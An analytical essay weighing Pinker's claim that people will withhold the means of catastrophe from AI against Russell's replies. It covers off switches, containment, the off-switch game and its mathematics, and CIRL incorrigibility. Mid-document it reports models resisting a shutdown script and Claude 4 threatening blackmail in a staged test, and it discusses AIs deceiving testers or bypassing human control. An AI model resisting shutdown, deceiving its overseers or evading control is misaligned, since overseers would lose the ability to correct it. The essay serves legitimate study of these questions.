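# Pinker's argument that humans will never cede AI the means for catastrophe

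## What Pinker argues

Steven Pinker is a cognitive psychologist at Harvard University who writes popular books on language, violence and human progress. Since at least 2015 he has publicly argued against the idea that artificial intelligence (AI) might wipe out humanity or take control away from it. Much of his case is that an AI, however clever, could do catastrophic harm only if somebody gave it control of infrastructure, factories or weapons, and that people sensible enough to build such a system would not do so without testing it first. One of his main opponents is Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a leading AI textbook, who set out his view in *Human Compatible* (2019) and debated the question with Pinker in 2020. In September 2026 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate, and the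 dispute resumed in print.

People in this dispute tend to conflate two claims. The *withholding claim* is that people will not give an AI control of the means to cause a catastrophe. The *switch-off claim* is that people could and would turn off an AI that became dangerous. Either could be true without the other. A utility might let an AI run its power grid but keep a working off switch. Or people might give an AI control of nothing, and it might still copy itself onto computers where nobody can find it to turn it off.

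A system's *objective* is what people build or train it to bring about. *Delegation* means letting the system take actions or make decisions without a person approving each one. *Containment* means limiting what it can reach, such as networks, machines or people. The withholding claim is roughly a prediction that people will keep delegation low and containment tight for any system that might be dangerous.

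### The argument, step by step

Pinker gave a compact version of the argument in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, his essay for the collection *Possible Minds* (2019). He takes on two fears there. One is that a machine smarter than people will want to rule them. The other is that a machine will harm people by accident, because it pursues some objective they gave it and ignores everything else they care about; the usual name for this is the value-alignment problem. Put together, his replies come to this:

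1. An AI can cause a catastrophe only through physical means: processors to run on, infrastructure to feed it, machinery to act through.
2. It cannot get those means unless people work to give it control of them.
3. People skilled enough to build so capable a system would test it before giving it that control.
4. Tests would show whether the system is dangerous.
5. So a dangerous system will not get the means to cause a catastrophe.

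Pinker's argument about physical means responds to the fear of a power-hungry machine. He doubts that intelligence brings a wish to dominate, because he thinks humans got that wish from natural selection and that it has no necessary link to intelligence. Even if an AI did want power, he writes, it would remain "an impotent brain in a vat" without human cooperation. He argues that it couldn't think its way out either, because learning about the world requires trying things in it, which can go no faster than the physical events involved. This is a strong argument against scenarios in which a computer becomes all-powerful minutes after it is turned on. It is weaker against slower scenarios, because people may cooperate without understanding what they are helping to bring about. They may build data centres and robots for a system because they are paid to, or because they believe it is safe.

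Pinker's point about testing responds to the fear of accidents. He calls the accident stories self-refuting because they require designers "so gifted that they can design an omniscient and omnipotent AI" yet foolish enough to give it control of everything without finding out how it works. The machine must also be brilliant enough to rewire brains and "so imbecilic that it would wreak havoc based on elementary blunders of misunderstanding". Pinker considers balancing conflicting goals and understanding what a speaker means to be part of intelligence, so no engineer could forget to install them. He says engineers develop real AI as they do other technology, in increments, testing it before use and continuing to adjust it.

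"Self-refuting" is too strong for the half about the designers. Technical skill and prudence are different traits, and many people in history have had a lot of one and little of the other. The people who build a system may also work in a different organisation from those who decide what it may control. Pinker has shown that the combination of such skill and such imprudence would be odd, which is a reason to think it unlikely.

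Pinker also frames the question in extreme terms. He writes of giving an AI "control of the universe", and of engineers who one morning "hand total control of the physical world to untested machines". People usually delegate in stages. A firm can let a system answer letters, then place orders, then run a warehouse, without ever deciding whether to give it control of the physical world. It looks close to certain that people would refuse to hand over the whole planet at once, but much less certain that they would refuse each small step, and those steps add up to greater control.

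Pinker had made these points before 2019. In a newspaper essay adapted from his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018), he describes the gifted-yet-idiotic designers and the brilliant-yet-imbecilic machine in almost the same words. He also groups annihilation by AI with the Y2K bug, the fear that computers would fail worldwide when the year 2000 arrived. He gave an earlier version of the argument in his answer to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), where he expected roboticists to build in safeguards out of the same common sense that went into table saws and space heaters. He added that progress in AI was "hype-defyingly slow", which left plenty of time for feedback, "with humans wielding the screwdriver at every stage".

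### A forecast and a piece of advice

Pinker grants that anyone can imagine a "Doomsday Computer", a malevolent, tamper-proof machine that has power over everything and never shuts down. His answer is "Don't build one."

This is hard to fault as advice, and Russell gives similar advice when he calls the usual way of designing AI systems broken. But Pinker's claim that humans will never give AI the means for catastrophe is a forecast, and good advice doesn't support it, because people constantly ignore good advice. If anything, the advice counts slightly against the forecast, since a warning is worth giving only where somebody might otherwise go ahead.

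Pinker has expressed this forecast with varying confidence. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations, Benefits, and Possible Existential Threat* (2020), he called it "self-evidently moronic" to give an AI one vague goal and control of the planet's infrastructure without testing it first, so moronic that he did not think engineers needed a warning. He later allowed that perhaps he had "overestimated the common sense of the AI community". The remark may be half ironic, but taken at face value, he was conceding that his forecast depends on that community's common sense and that he could be wrong about it.

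### Who says people can just switch it off

When Eric Schmidt was executive chairman of Google, he responded to Elon Musk's and Stephen Hawking's alarms about AI by asking whether people wouldn't notice a takeover under way, and then "don't you think humans would then go about turning these computers off?" Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, quotes the remark in Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet* (2017). Shermer also cites the engineer Alan Winfield, who had listed the things that must all happen before AI becomes a danger. People must build an AI equal to a human, the AI must come to understand its own workings, improve itself into a superintelligence (an AI well beyond human ability) and start consuming resources, and people must "fail to pull the plug".

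A chain of conditions like that lowers the overall probability, but how much depends on whether the conditions are independent, and here they are not. A system that has met all the earlier conditions is the kind that would be hardest to turn off, so the chance that people fail to do so could be high, even though most people can turn off a computer most of the time.

People often attribute the same claim to Pinker. In 2023 the podcaster Joseph Walker hosted Pinker and the physicist David Deutsch in *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, where Walker attributed to Pinker the view that "we can always just turn it off if it is malevolent". Pinker neither adopted nor disowned the sentence. He said that sophisticated systems take large networks of people to build, that those people are subject to the ordinary constraints of companies and institutions, and that a teenager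 in a basement will not outdo the technology firms and the government put together. He also said that we don't know whether well-meaning users of AI will outwit someone who uses it to engineer a virus. Walker had also asked about competitive pressure, the loss a firm or state risks by keeping human approval when its rivals drop it. Pinker's appeal to institutions only partly answers this, since the rivals are institutions too.

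Pinker did mention pulling the plug in that conversation, while discussing a moral question. He doubted that anyone would want to prosecute a person for murder for shutting down ChatGPT.

Pinker comes closest to the switch-off claim when he discusses whether a machine would resist. Many AI researchers expect capable systems to acquire *instrumental goals*, which a system pursues because they help it achieve its objective. The standard example is staying switched on, because a system that is off achieves nothing. In the Future of Life Institute conversation, Pinker called this reasoning fallacious. He said that his iPhone does nothing to stop him dropping it into a toilet, and that a bee dies when it stings because its programming serves the colony. These examples show that a complex system need not preserve itself, but they are weaker evidence about machines that make plans, which an iPhone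 does not do. Russell's answer on switching off concerns machines that plan.

Pinker's imaginary Doomsday Computer is "always on" and "tamperproof", so by definition nobody could turn it off. His protection against it comes earlier, when people decide what to build, so refuting Schmidt would leave most of Pinker's argument unaffected.

### The record of safety engineering

The best evidence for Pinker's forecast is how industrial societies have handled other dangerous machines. At the start of the twentieth century, he writes, Western societies tolerated shocking rates of death and mutilation in factories, homes and transport. Then people came to value human life more highly, and governments and engineers introduced countless regulations, devices and design changes. Death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have since fallen by more than 95 percent from their peaks, and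 often by 99 percent. Pinker thinks even the excessive rules, such as the ban on using a mobile phone near a petrol pump, support his forecast, because a society that cautious seems unlikely to give an untested machine control of the physical world.

Pinker offers a second piece of evidence in the same essay, though for a different purpose. Rich democracies have long had the means to put a government camera in every bar and bedroom, but they have not done so because their governments lack the will and could not enforce it on people used to speaking their minds. This example is closer to the withholding claim than falling accident rates are, because it shows a society declining to use a capability it already has because of its norms and laws.

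Pinker's argument also has a commercial side. In the conversation Walker hosted, he pointed out that a car without brakes or a steering wheel is useless, so these parts are not safety extras. Likewise, a bicycle tyre that blows out is a bad tyre, and firms don't need to hire a separate team of engineers to work on blowouts. If most of AI safety is like this, firms will supply it for the same reason they supply working products.

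All of this deserves weight, but the improvement came from what Pinker calls "feedback from accident statistics". That feedback requires many accidents and a society that survives to count the dead and rewrite the rules. Deutsch, who largely agrees with Pinker about present-day AI, recalled in 2023 that a steam locomotive killed a member of parliament on the first day the public saw one. He meant that no technology is completely safe. But railways became safe because the country survived its early crashes, and nobody could improve a technology after a disaster that ended or permanently disabled their civilisation.

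Pinker can reply that AI will also fail in small ways first, and that engineers will learn from those failures. Russell agrees that early warnings are probable. Whether they would be enough depends on how closely the small failures resemble the large one. Pinker told Walker that the real safety problems will show up as people develop particular applications and see the harms, "many of which probably can't be anticipated until they're actually built". That is a sensible view of technology in general, but it is hard to reconcile with the assumption that tests will find the danger before anyone hands over control.

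### Russell on testing and on multiple goals

In the Future of Life Institute conversation, Pinker said engineers should "test the living daylights out of any system" before they put it in charge of anything. Russell objected to the confidence people would draw from the testing, not to the testing itself. He said Intel tested its Pentium chip on billions of multiplications and still shipped a chip that got some wrong. Formal verification, in which engineers prove mathematically that a design meets its specification, would have caught the error.

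Russell argues that even that would not be enough for an AI that acts in the world. A multiplier's specification covers only its inputs and outputs. With a powerful AI, people want the combination of the system and the world to develop in ways they will be pleased about, and testing for that would require simulating the world and every way the system might use it. The Pentium was the easy case because its task was narrow and anyone could check the answers, but the testers still missed the fault.

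Pinker also argued that nobody builds machines with a single goal. Car designers want a car to get from A to B quickly, but they also fit brakes, a muffler and a catalytic converter. In the stories where an AI floods a town to regulate the water behind a dam, or gives people tumours to research a cure for cancer, the AI has been given one goal and nothing else, which no competent engineer would do.

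Russell called the distinction a red herring. However many goals a system has, it must trade them off somehow, and once it can do that it has a single ranking of possible futures. The simplest way to picture this is a weighted sum. If the goals are *g*₁ to *g*ₙ, the system tries to make

*U* = *w*₁*g*₁ + *w*₂*g*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*g*ₙ

as large as it can, where each *w* is the importance its designers gave to that goal. Anything they left out has, in effect, a weight of zero. Suppose that changing some omitted quantity brings even a slight gain in one of the listed goals. Nothing in the sum pushes back, so the best plan by the system's lights changes that quantity as far as it will go. Russell's example of an omission was the colour of the sky. It is on nobody's list of human values, because nobody has had to choose it, and a great many people would mind if it turned orange with pink stripes. A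 list with a thousand entries, he thought, would probably still lack a million.

Russell has the stronger argument on this point. Giving an AI more goals makes the problem smaller but doesn't change its form, and cars have brakes because somebody thought to add them.

Pinker's best answer was that the messiness that stops engineers from foreseeing everything a system might do also limits the system's power, because it can't foresee everything people might do. If the world is too chaotic to test against, he argued, it is also too chaotic for a machine to master, and the all-conquering AI of the stories will be clumsy and full of errors. This counts against scenarios where every step of a machine's plan succeeds. But a tester has to rule out every route to disaster, while a system that does harm has to find only one, and it can do so even by accident.

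Russell also gave an example of people who had already done what Pinker expects them not to do. Yann LeCun, then a leading AI scientist at Facebook, had told him that only a very stupid person would give a powerful system the wrong objective and then release it worldwide. Russell asked whether he meant something like maximising clicks. LeCun answered that Facebook had stopped doing that years ago, and when Russell asked why, he said that it was the incorrect objective. The harm was nowhere near extinction, and the company did change course, which is the kind of correction Pinker's argument predicts, but it did so only after deployment.

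Pinker and Russell disagreed similarly about nuclear power. Pinker thinks that fear of accidents did more damage than the accidents because it kept countries from replacing fossil fuels with nuclear power. Russell replied that Japan's nuclear industry was neither unsophisticated nor careless, yet the Fukushima accident still happened. He argued that a safety culture consists of people pointing out how a design could fail, which he thought he was doing.

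A disagreement about *expected value*, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities, lay behind this. Pinker objected to multiplying a minute chance of extinction by a nearly infinite loss, because the same calculation would justify precautions against killer gerbils. Russell answered that if the world were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on breeding killer gerbils, it would be reasonable to ask whether that was wise. Pinker's objection works only if the chance of extinction really is minute, and his claim that humans will withhold the means for catastrophe is a large part of his case that it is. The two men were not far apart on the outcome. Russell did not find it especially plausible that AI would destroy humanity, partly because he expected people to see warnings and impose strict limits. He expected this restraint to come from people who had taken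 the danger seriously, while Pinker expected it to come from ordinary engineering sense.

### The 2026 exchange with Scott Alexander

In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) turned down the debate because he considers debates a spectator sport and a poor way to find the truth. He stood by his judgement that "most of the doomer scenarios are preposterous", starting with the machine that turns human bodies into paperclips. He also restated his view that any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can know only what it has learned from observation and experiment. This view underlies the brain in a vat, since a mind that has to learn by experiment needs access to the world, and people control that access.

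In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) disputed the implied limit on AI's intelligence. He wrote that OpenAI's language model GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that a slightly more advanced internal model has solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. He sees no argument for expecting the improvement to stop just short of human level.

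Alexander's examples weaken one support for Pinker's position, his 2015 claim that AI advances slowly enough for safeguards to keep up. They do much less to weaken his claim that humans will withhold the means for catastrophe. Solving a problem in fluid dynamics does not give a model ownership of a factory. Greater ability does, however, make delegation more tempting, because people gain more by delegating to a system that does the work well.

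Pinker published a much longer essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), in November. It opens with the grimmer ending of "AI 2027", a forecast that Alexander co-wrote. In that ending, the AI covers the prairies and icecaps with factories, then kills almost everyone with biological weapons and hunts down the survivors with drones. Pinker plainly means the reader to find this far-fetched. Yet one detail he quotes, that the AI waits until "it looks like alignment was solved", bears directly on his own argument. People in such a story could be deceived without being idiots, because what they see suggests that the AI is safe. This once again challenges the assumption that a dangerous system would look dangerous when tested.

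Pinker also repeats Alexander's odds of human extinction by AI, which range from one in five to one in three. According to Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, Pinker dismisses such figures as "moods with decimal points". Robbins also notes that the two men agree on more than their tone suggests, since both think AI is dangerous and want governments to regulate it without banning it. If that reading is fair, Pinker's claim that humans will withhold the means for catastrophe relies less on common sense than his line about idiotic designers suggests. He wrote in 2019 that political freedom depends on norms and institutions that people have to maintain, and the same would have to be true of keeping dangerous machines away from the means of catastrophe.

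## Russell's replies on switching off and containing AI

In *Can Digital Computers Think?* (1951), a BBC radio talk, the British mathematician Alan Turing supposed that machines might one day think better than people do. Even if people could keep them subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", he said, the species should feel greatly humbled. In an essay for OpenMind, Russell called Turing's reliance on the off switch misplaced, but in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), he wrote that Turing "did not put much faith in it". The second reading is better, because Turing mentioned the off switch only as a hypothetical, and in a lecture in Manchester the same year he said he expected machines to take control at some stage.

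Russell quotes the radio talk in *Human Compatible* (2019), which has a chapter surveying the public debate about AI. Near the end of that chapter, he lists the quick fixes that people propose when they first hear of the danger: switching the machine off, putting it in a box, working in teams with it, merging with it, or not giving it human goals. He says that switching off is often the first idea people have, and admits that he looked for an easy way out himself. He names Pinker several times in the chapter, but never as someone who proposes the off switch.

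### Why a machine might resist

Russell's short answer is that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The longer version goes like this:

1. A system has an objective, such as fetching coffee, and chooses the actions it expects to achieve it.
2. If somebody turns it off on the way, the coffee never arrives.
3. Staying on therefore helps with the objective. The same holds for curing cancer or calculating the digits of pi, so staying on becomes an instrumental goal for a system with almost any objective.
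4. A sufficiently capable system will work out that people may try to turn it off.
5. It will therefore take steps to prevent this before they try.

The machine does not need to fear death or have any instinct that an engineer put in. Russell remarks that Isaac Asimov's Third Law of Robotics, which requires robots to protect their own existence, is therefore unnecessary.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved a formal version in 2024, which Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets out and criticises. In Thornley's model, people press a system's off switch with probability *g* if the system leaves the switch alone, and with a lower probability *f* if it interferes. The simplest case is a system that maximises expected value. Say it scores *A* if it stays on and *B* if it goes off. By interfering, it gains

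(*g* − *f*) × (*A* − *B*)

which is positive whenever it expects to do better on than off. If interference cuts the chance of a shutdown from 10 percent to 1 percent, and the system scores 100 when on and nothing when off, it gains 9 points. Thornley's result also works in reverse, so a system that expected to do better off would press the switch itself. He assumes that the system cares only about what happens as a result, and not about whether it tampered with the switch.

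The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the argument about a decade before Russell's book, and Russell credits him. *The basic AI drives* (2008) lists self-protection among several "drives" that Omohundro expected in advanced AI systems of any design. He described the drives as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". Engineers may therefore be able to counteract them, and much of the later argument is about how hard that would be. In slides that the Future of Life Institute (2017) put online, Russell set the coffee line beside Turing's remark and asked how anyone could prevent the problem.

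The last two steps depend on how capable the system is. Russell agrees that with stupid machines of limited scope, people had a good chance of switching them off, fixing the problem and trying again. Eric Schmidt's confidence in the off switch was reasonable for the computers he knew. There may also be a period when systems have a reason to resist but do it badly, which would warn people. Russell worries about the more capable machines that would come later. Such a machine's best plan might include keeping people convinced that its objective is fine until it is ready to act, so its good behaviour would be poor evidence of safety.

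Russell says that claiming we can "just switch off" a superintelligent machine is like claiming we can beat AlphaGo, the program that defeated the world's best Go players, by putting stones on the right squares. This is a good point about foresight, but Go players start out roughly equal, whereas people who control a machine's electricity, buildings and network connections start far ahead. A weak player with a big enough head start can beat a champion. The size of that head start depends on what people have let the machine reach. In the film *Transcendence*, which Russell uses as an illustration, the machine escapes shutdown by copying itself onto millions of computers, which it can do only because it has access to the internet. So Russell's reply is most convincing where people have already given the machine some of the means for catastrophe that Pinker says they will never cede.

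People can also make a system hard to turn off even if the system doesn't resist. Russell's example is the smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain, a record shared among many computers. Designers built these programs so that nobody could interrupt them without taking control of a very large number of machines. In other cases the switch works, but using it does serious damage. Russell mentions a computer fault in April 2018 that delayed or cancelled fifteen thousand flights in Europe. An official who knows that a shutdown will do that much damage may wait too long to be sure it is necessary.

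### The iPhone, the bee and what training produces

Pinker's bee fits the instrumental-goal argument quite well, because dying for the colony serves the bee's objective better than staying alive. In Thornley's terms, *B* is larger than *A*. People who accept the argument allow for such cases. For example, the LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* describes an AI that might destroy itself to make way for a stronger one with the same goals.

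The argument doesn't apply to Pinker's iPhone, because the phone doesn't choose actions by predicting their results. So self-preservation isn't logically necessary, but training may or may not produce it in a system that does plan.

In the Future of Life Institute conversation, Pinker said that somebody could program a phone to whine, cry and refuse orders as its battery ran down, but "We wouldn't buy one." Firms do have a commercial reason to avoid products that fight their owners. However, customers will also pay for a system that keeps working despite obstacles, and a shutdown can be one of those obstacles. Russell replied with Omohundro's point that a powerful optimiser will try to acquire computing power and other resources, whatever goals people give it. He did not address the phone or the bee.

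Thorstad's objection is better than either of Pinker's examples. A system may have many goals, and staying on may help with one while conflicting with another, such as respect for what people want. To predict what the system will do, we need to know all its goals and how much weight each has. Thorstad adds that anyone using the argument to support a fear of extinction has to show that systems would resist being switched off in the particular situations where staying on would cause a catastrophe. This doesn't follow from the general claim, because a catastrophe would ruin many goals.

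He is right that the argument needs these extra premises, and it is weaker than Russell's "won't work" suggests. But the right weights may be hard to find. Suppose the designers of the system above subtract 10 points whenever it interferes with its switch. This deters the system when interference gains it 9 points. If people become alarmed and the chance of a shutdown rises to 50 percent, however, cutting that chance to 1 percent gains the system 49 points, so a fixed penalty would fail just when people most wanted the switch to work. Designers could choose a much larger penalty, but they would still have to define interference broadly enough to cover actions such as talking people out of pressing the button.

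### Shutdown tests on language models

Researchers have begun to test what training produces. In 2025 Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, which studies risks from AI, gave thirteen leading language models a series of maths problems. By Thorstad's account, the models learned partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a script to shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. Three models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88 and 95 percent of the time.

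When the researchers told the models to comply with shutdown requests, resistance fell to 0 percent in GPT-5 and 2 percent in o3, but only to 72 percent in Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance fell to 67 percent when they added that it should comply even if this interfered with its current task, and to 2 percent only when they told it to put shutdown above everything else.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, researchers at Google DeepMind, replied in 2025 that ambiguous instructions explained much of this resistance. The models had a task to finish and had not been told clearly what complying would involve. According to Thorstad, the three leading models the researchers tested stopped resisting once the instructions spelled this out. They also stopped when told that they were being shut down because they would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system.

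A model with a survival instinct should have resisted more after hearing that, so this is good evidence that these models didn't have one. It is less of a problem for Russell, whose argument never relied on such an instinct. The models resisted when shutdown looked like an obstacle to the task and stopped resisting when it was clearly part of what people wanted, which is roughly how a system pursuing its instructions would behave. It is reassuring that clear wording changed the outcome so easily, but a maths quiz can't show whether it would do so in a system whose real objective differed from its instructions.

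Thorstad also urges caution because Schlatter's team ran one study of one task, nothing harmful depended on it, and most of the stubborn resistance came from a single model. He also discusses a staged test in which Anthropic's Claude 4 threatened to expose a fictional supervisor's affair unless the supervisor called off its shutdown. He thinks sceptics can accept that some future systems will resist shutdown in some situations unless people intervene substantially, but he disputes the further inference that they would resist shutdown in a catastrophe. That seems a fair reading, although no responsible experimenter could test the catastrophic case directly. The models also date from 2025, and more capable ones have since replaced them, so their resistance rates are a poor guide to current systems.

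Pinker could cite this episode as some support for his view, since testers found a fault and better instructions mostly removed it. But outside researchers found the fault when the three models were already on the market, and his argument depends on testing before release.

### Putting it in a box

If the off switch is unreliable, people might contain the machine and use it only to answer questions, a design researchers call an Oracle AI. Russell's version can read all the information humanity has but has no direct access to the internet, and it replies only with yes, no or a probability. In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom judged that an Oracle AI might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

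Russell argues that an oracle would study its own world, including the hardware it runs on and the beings who keep asking it questions. If its objective is to give accurate answers in reasonable time, it has a reason to break out and acquire more computing power, and to control the questioners so that they ask only easy questions. He also writes that nobody has yet invented a firewall that is secure against ordinary humans, let alone superintelligent machines.

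Even a perfect barrier would leave a problem, because people build an oracle in order to act on its answers. Russell imagines asking one whether an infectious organism causes Alzheimer's disease. If it answers yes, laboratories will redirect their money and doctors will change their prescriptions, so the machine will have affected the world through people's deliberate choices. Restricting it to yes or no helps less than one might expect, since each answer can halve the remaining possibilities, and twenty answers are enough to pick one option out of 2²⁰, or about a million. Containment therefore involves a trade-off, because the machine becomes less isolated as people rely on it more. People could remove its influence entirely only by ignoring its answers, which would defeat the purpose of building it.

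Russell still considers containment an option. He suggests limiting an oracle to conclusions that provably follow from its information, but notes that this leaves open how to control the process that decides which calculations to do. At a workshop in 2018, he and his colleagues discussed what they would do if they knew that superintelligence was less than a decade away. He proposed persuading developers to hold off on general-purpose agents and build an oracle instead. He reasoned that they might agree because an oracle would still be worth trillions of dollars, and that it would almost certainly be easier to control.

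Russell and Pinker would both withhold direct control of the world from AI. Pinker told Russell in 2020 that the alternative to an all-purpose optimiser was "building tools that solve specific problems". He expects developers to withhold control anyway, while Russell thinks somebody would have to persuade them.

### Teams, mergers and missing goals

Russell deals more briefly with other suggestions, such as companies' claim that AI will work alongside people in teams. David Kenny, then an IBM executive, assured the US Congress that such systems augment human intelligence and don't replace workers. Russell thinks the slogan helps a little by drawing attention to the need for machines whose objectives match ours, since a team fails if its members want different things. But putting AI in a team doesn't give it those objectives or settle who is in charge. Elsewhere in the book, Russell describes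 robots that fetch a warehouse worker's bins while algorithms decide where she stands and what she picks up.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil sees merging with machines as progress, while Elon Musk, whose company Neuralink is developing devices to connect brains to computers, sees it as self-defence. Russell thinks such a connection might work even before anyone fully understands it, because brains adapt well to hardware such as cochlear implants. He objects, however, that if people need brain surgery to survive their own technology, they have probably made a mistake earlier. His objection is a reason to look for something better, but it doesn't show that merging would fail.

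Russell names Pinker when he discusses the last suggestion, which is to leave human goals out of AI. Yann LeCun had argued that AIs will have no self-preservation instinct or jealousy unless people build them in. Pinker wrote that the doom stories project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence, and that AI might instead develop along female lines, able to solve problems but with no wish to dominate. Russell replies that self-preservation and the pursuit of resources will arise whether or not anyone builds them in, as means to whatever objective the machine has. Leaving out objectives altogether is no better, because a machine with none has no reason to prefer one action to another.

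Pinker and Russell agree more than this exchange suggests. Pinker holds that goals are separate from intelligence, and Russell cites him as accepting that view, which Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis. Russell also doesn't think machines will want power for its own sake. The two differ over whether a machine would seek power as a means to its other goals, so Russell's reply to Pinker depends on the strength of the instrumental-goal argument.

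Russell also criticises Pinker by name for saying that a culture of safety makes warnings about AI unnecessary. He compares this to telling witnesses of a hit-and-run not to call an ambulance because somebody will call one.

Russell finds something useful in Pinker's complaint about machines that are both brilliant and imbecilic. He agrees that a machine would seem stupid if it changed the colour of the sky while people were visibly upset about it. Russell thinks this seems stupid to us because we care about what other people want and know that we don't know all of it. He proposes building both traits into machines, and argues that a machine with them would have a reason to let people switch it off.

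## The off-switch game

Russell and three colleagues had already published a mathematical version of this argument. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot whose only objective is to do what is best for one person. She knows what she wants but can't write all of it down, so the robot is uncertain about it. She can press the robot's off switch, but the robot can disable the switch first.

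The robot is considering a single action. Its value to her is *U*, which is positive if the action would leave her better off than doing nothing and negative if it would leave her worse off. The robot moves first and has three options:

1. It can act at once, bypassing her. The result is worth *U*.
2. It can switch itself off. The result is worth 0.
3. It can tell her what it plans to do and wait. If she lets it go ahead, the result is worth *U*, and if she switches it off, the result is worth 0.

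### Why waiting pays

Suppose first that she is rational, in the sense that she approves the action when *U* is zero or more and presses the switch when it is negative. Waiting then yields whichever is larger, *U* or 0. Writing E for expected value, the three options are worth:

- acting: E[*U*]
- switching off: 0
- waiting: E[max(*U*, 0)]

max(*U*, 0) is always at least as large as both *U* and 0, so its average is at least as large as both E[*U*] and 0. Waiting is therefore never worse than acting or switching off. If the robot thinks that *U* might be positive and might be negative, waiting is strictly better than acting, because she would stop the harmful cases, and strictly better than switching off, because she would allow the good ones.

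Russell's example in *Human Compatible* is an AI assistant deciding whether to book its owner an expensive hotel. It estimates that the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere from −40 to 60, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If it asks first, there is a 60 percent chance that she accepts, which is worth 30 on average, and a 40 percent chance that she refuses, which is worth 0. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. This is 8 more than booking without asking, because her refusal removes a 40 percent chance of losing 20 on average.

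A robot that is certain of *U* gains nothing by asking its owner first. If it is sure the hotel is worth 10, booking yields 10, and so does asking a rational owner. If she might refuse by mistake, asking yields less, and the robot does better to book. A system with a fixed objective is in this position because it takes its own measure of success as correct. When somebody turns it off, it learns nothing about what it should have been doing.

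### When people make mistakes

Now suppose that the owner chooses wrongly with probability *e*, whether the booking is good or bad. Asking is worth

0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 30 + 0.4 × *e* × (−20) = 18 − 26*e*

which falls below 10 once *e* exceeds 8/26, or about 0.31. The assistant would put up with an owner who is wrong three times in ten, but it would bypass one who is wrong a third of the time.

A more confident robot tolerates far fewer mistakes. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) changes the range to between −10 and 90, so the robot is 90 percent sure its owner wants the hotel. Booking at once is then worth 40, and asking a rational owner is worth 40.5. If she errs at rate *e*, asking is worth 40.5 − 41*e*, so the robot stops asking once her error rate exceeds about 1.2 percent. At that rate, roughly nine in ten of her refusals would still be correct. The robot books without asking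 anyway because a mistaken refusal loses 45 on average and a correct one saves only 5.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) extends the calculation to any beliefs the robot holds and any pattern of human mistakes. The robot's choice depends on five numbers: the chance that the action is good, its average value if good and if bad, and the chance that the human decides correctly in each case. The human's two kinds of mistake have very different effects. If the hotel owner approves a fraction *e* of bad bookings but never refuses good ones, asking is worth 18 − 8*e*, which never drops below 10, the value of acting without asking. If she instead refuses a fraction *e* of good bookings but never approves bad ones, asking is worth 18 − 18*e*, and the robot prefers to act once she refuses more than 44 percent of good bookings.

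False alarms give the robot its reason to bypass the owner. An owner who approves everything gives it no reason to disable the switch, but her switch is then useless. A nervous owner who presses the switch at the first suspicion does give it a reason, which is a problem because people facing a possibly dangerous machine would want to be nervous. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) reach a related requirement. One of their conditions for a preference-learning system to shut down when it should is that people never request a shutdown when continuing would be better.

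Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that a robot should sometimes ignore people. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child a big red off switch. In their version of human error, people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, worked out exactly when a robot would wait under that version, if its beliefs about *U* follow a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*. It waits when

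|*μ*| ≤ *σ*² / 2*β*

where *β* measures how erratic the human's choices are. Greater uncertainty makes the robot more willing to wait, while a stronger opinion about the action or a more erratic human makes it less willing.

### Obedience and mistaken beliefs

In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied a robot that infers what a person wants from a series of her orders. They proved that the best possible robot obeys every order only if the person is perfectly rational. Otherwise it can serve her better by sometimes disobeying, and in their simulations it obeyed less as it learned more.

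This holds only if the robot has the right model of what people might care about. When Milli and colleagues left some of the things that mattered to the person out of the model, the robot obeyed too little and could do worse than one that obeyed blindly. Adding irrelevant things made it more obedient. Russell's complaint about lists of goals therefore applies to lists of possible goals too. If a robot's model doesn't include the possibility that people care about the colour of the sky, the robot won't take an objection to an orange sky as evidence that they do. The team advised giving robots too many possibilities rather than too few, and having them obey for a trial period while checking whether their model can account for the orders.

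A programming mistake can have the same effect. The off-switch game is part of a wider framework called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), in which a machine learns a person's objective by working with them. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a robot that can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one. The risky action is worth 2 in half of all cases and −50 in the other half, and only the human knows which case applies. There is also a 10 percent chance that the programmers have typed a plus instead of a minus, which makes the robot expect to gain 54 from the risky action when the human would lose 50.

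The faulty robot is as uncertain about her preferences as a sound one, but it ignores her order to shut down because the risky action looks better to it in both cases. The disaster happens 5 percent of the time, and she loses an average of 2.5 from it, more than the 2 she could gain at best. If the programmers force the robot to stop whenever she tells it to, she can gain an average of 0.9. She loses this advantage if the robot finds a way to bypass the point where the button works.

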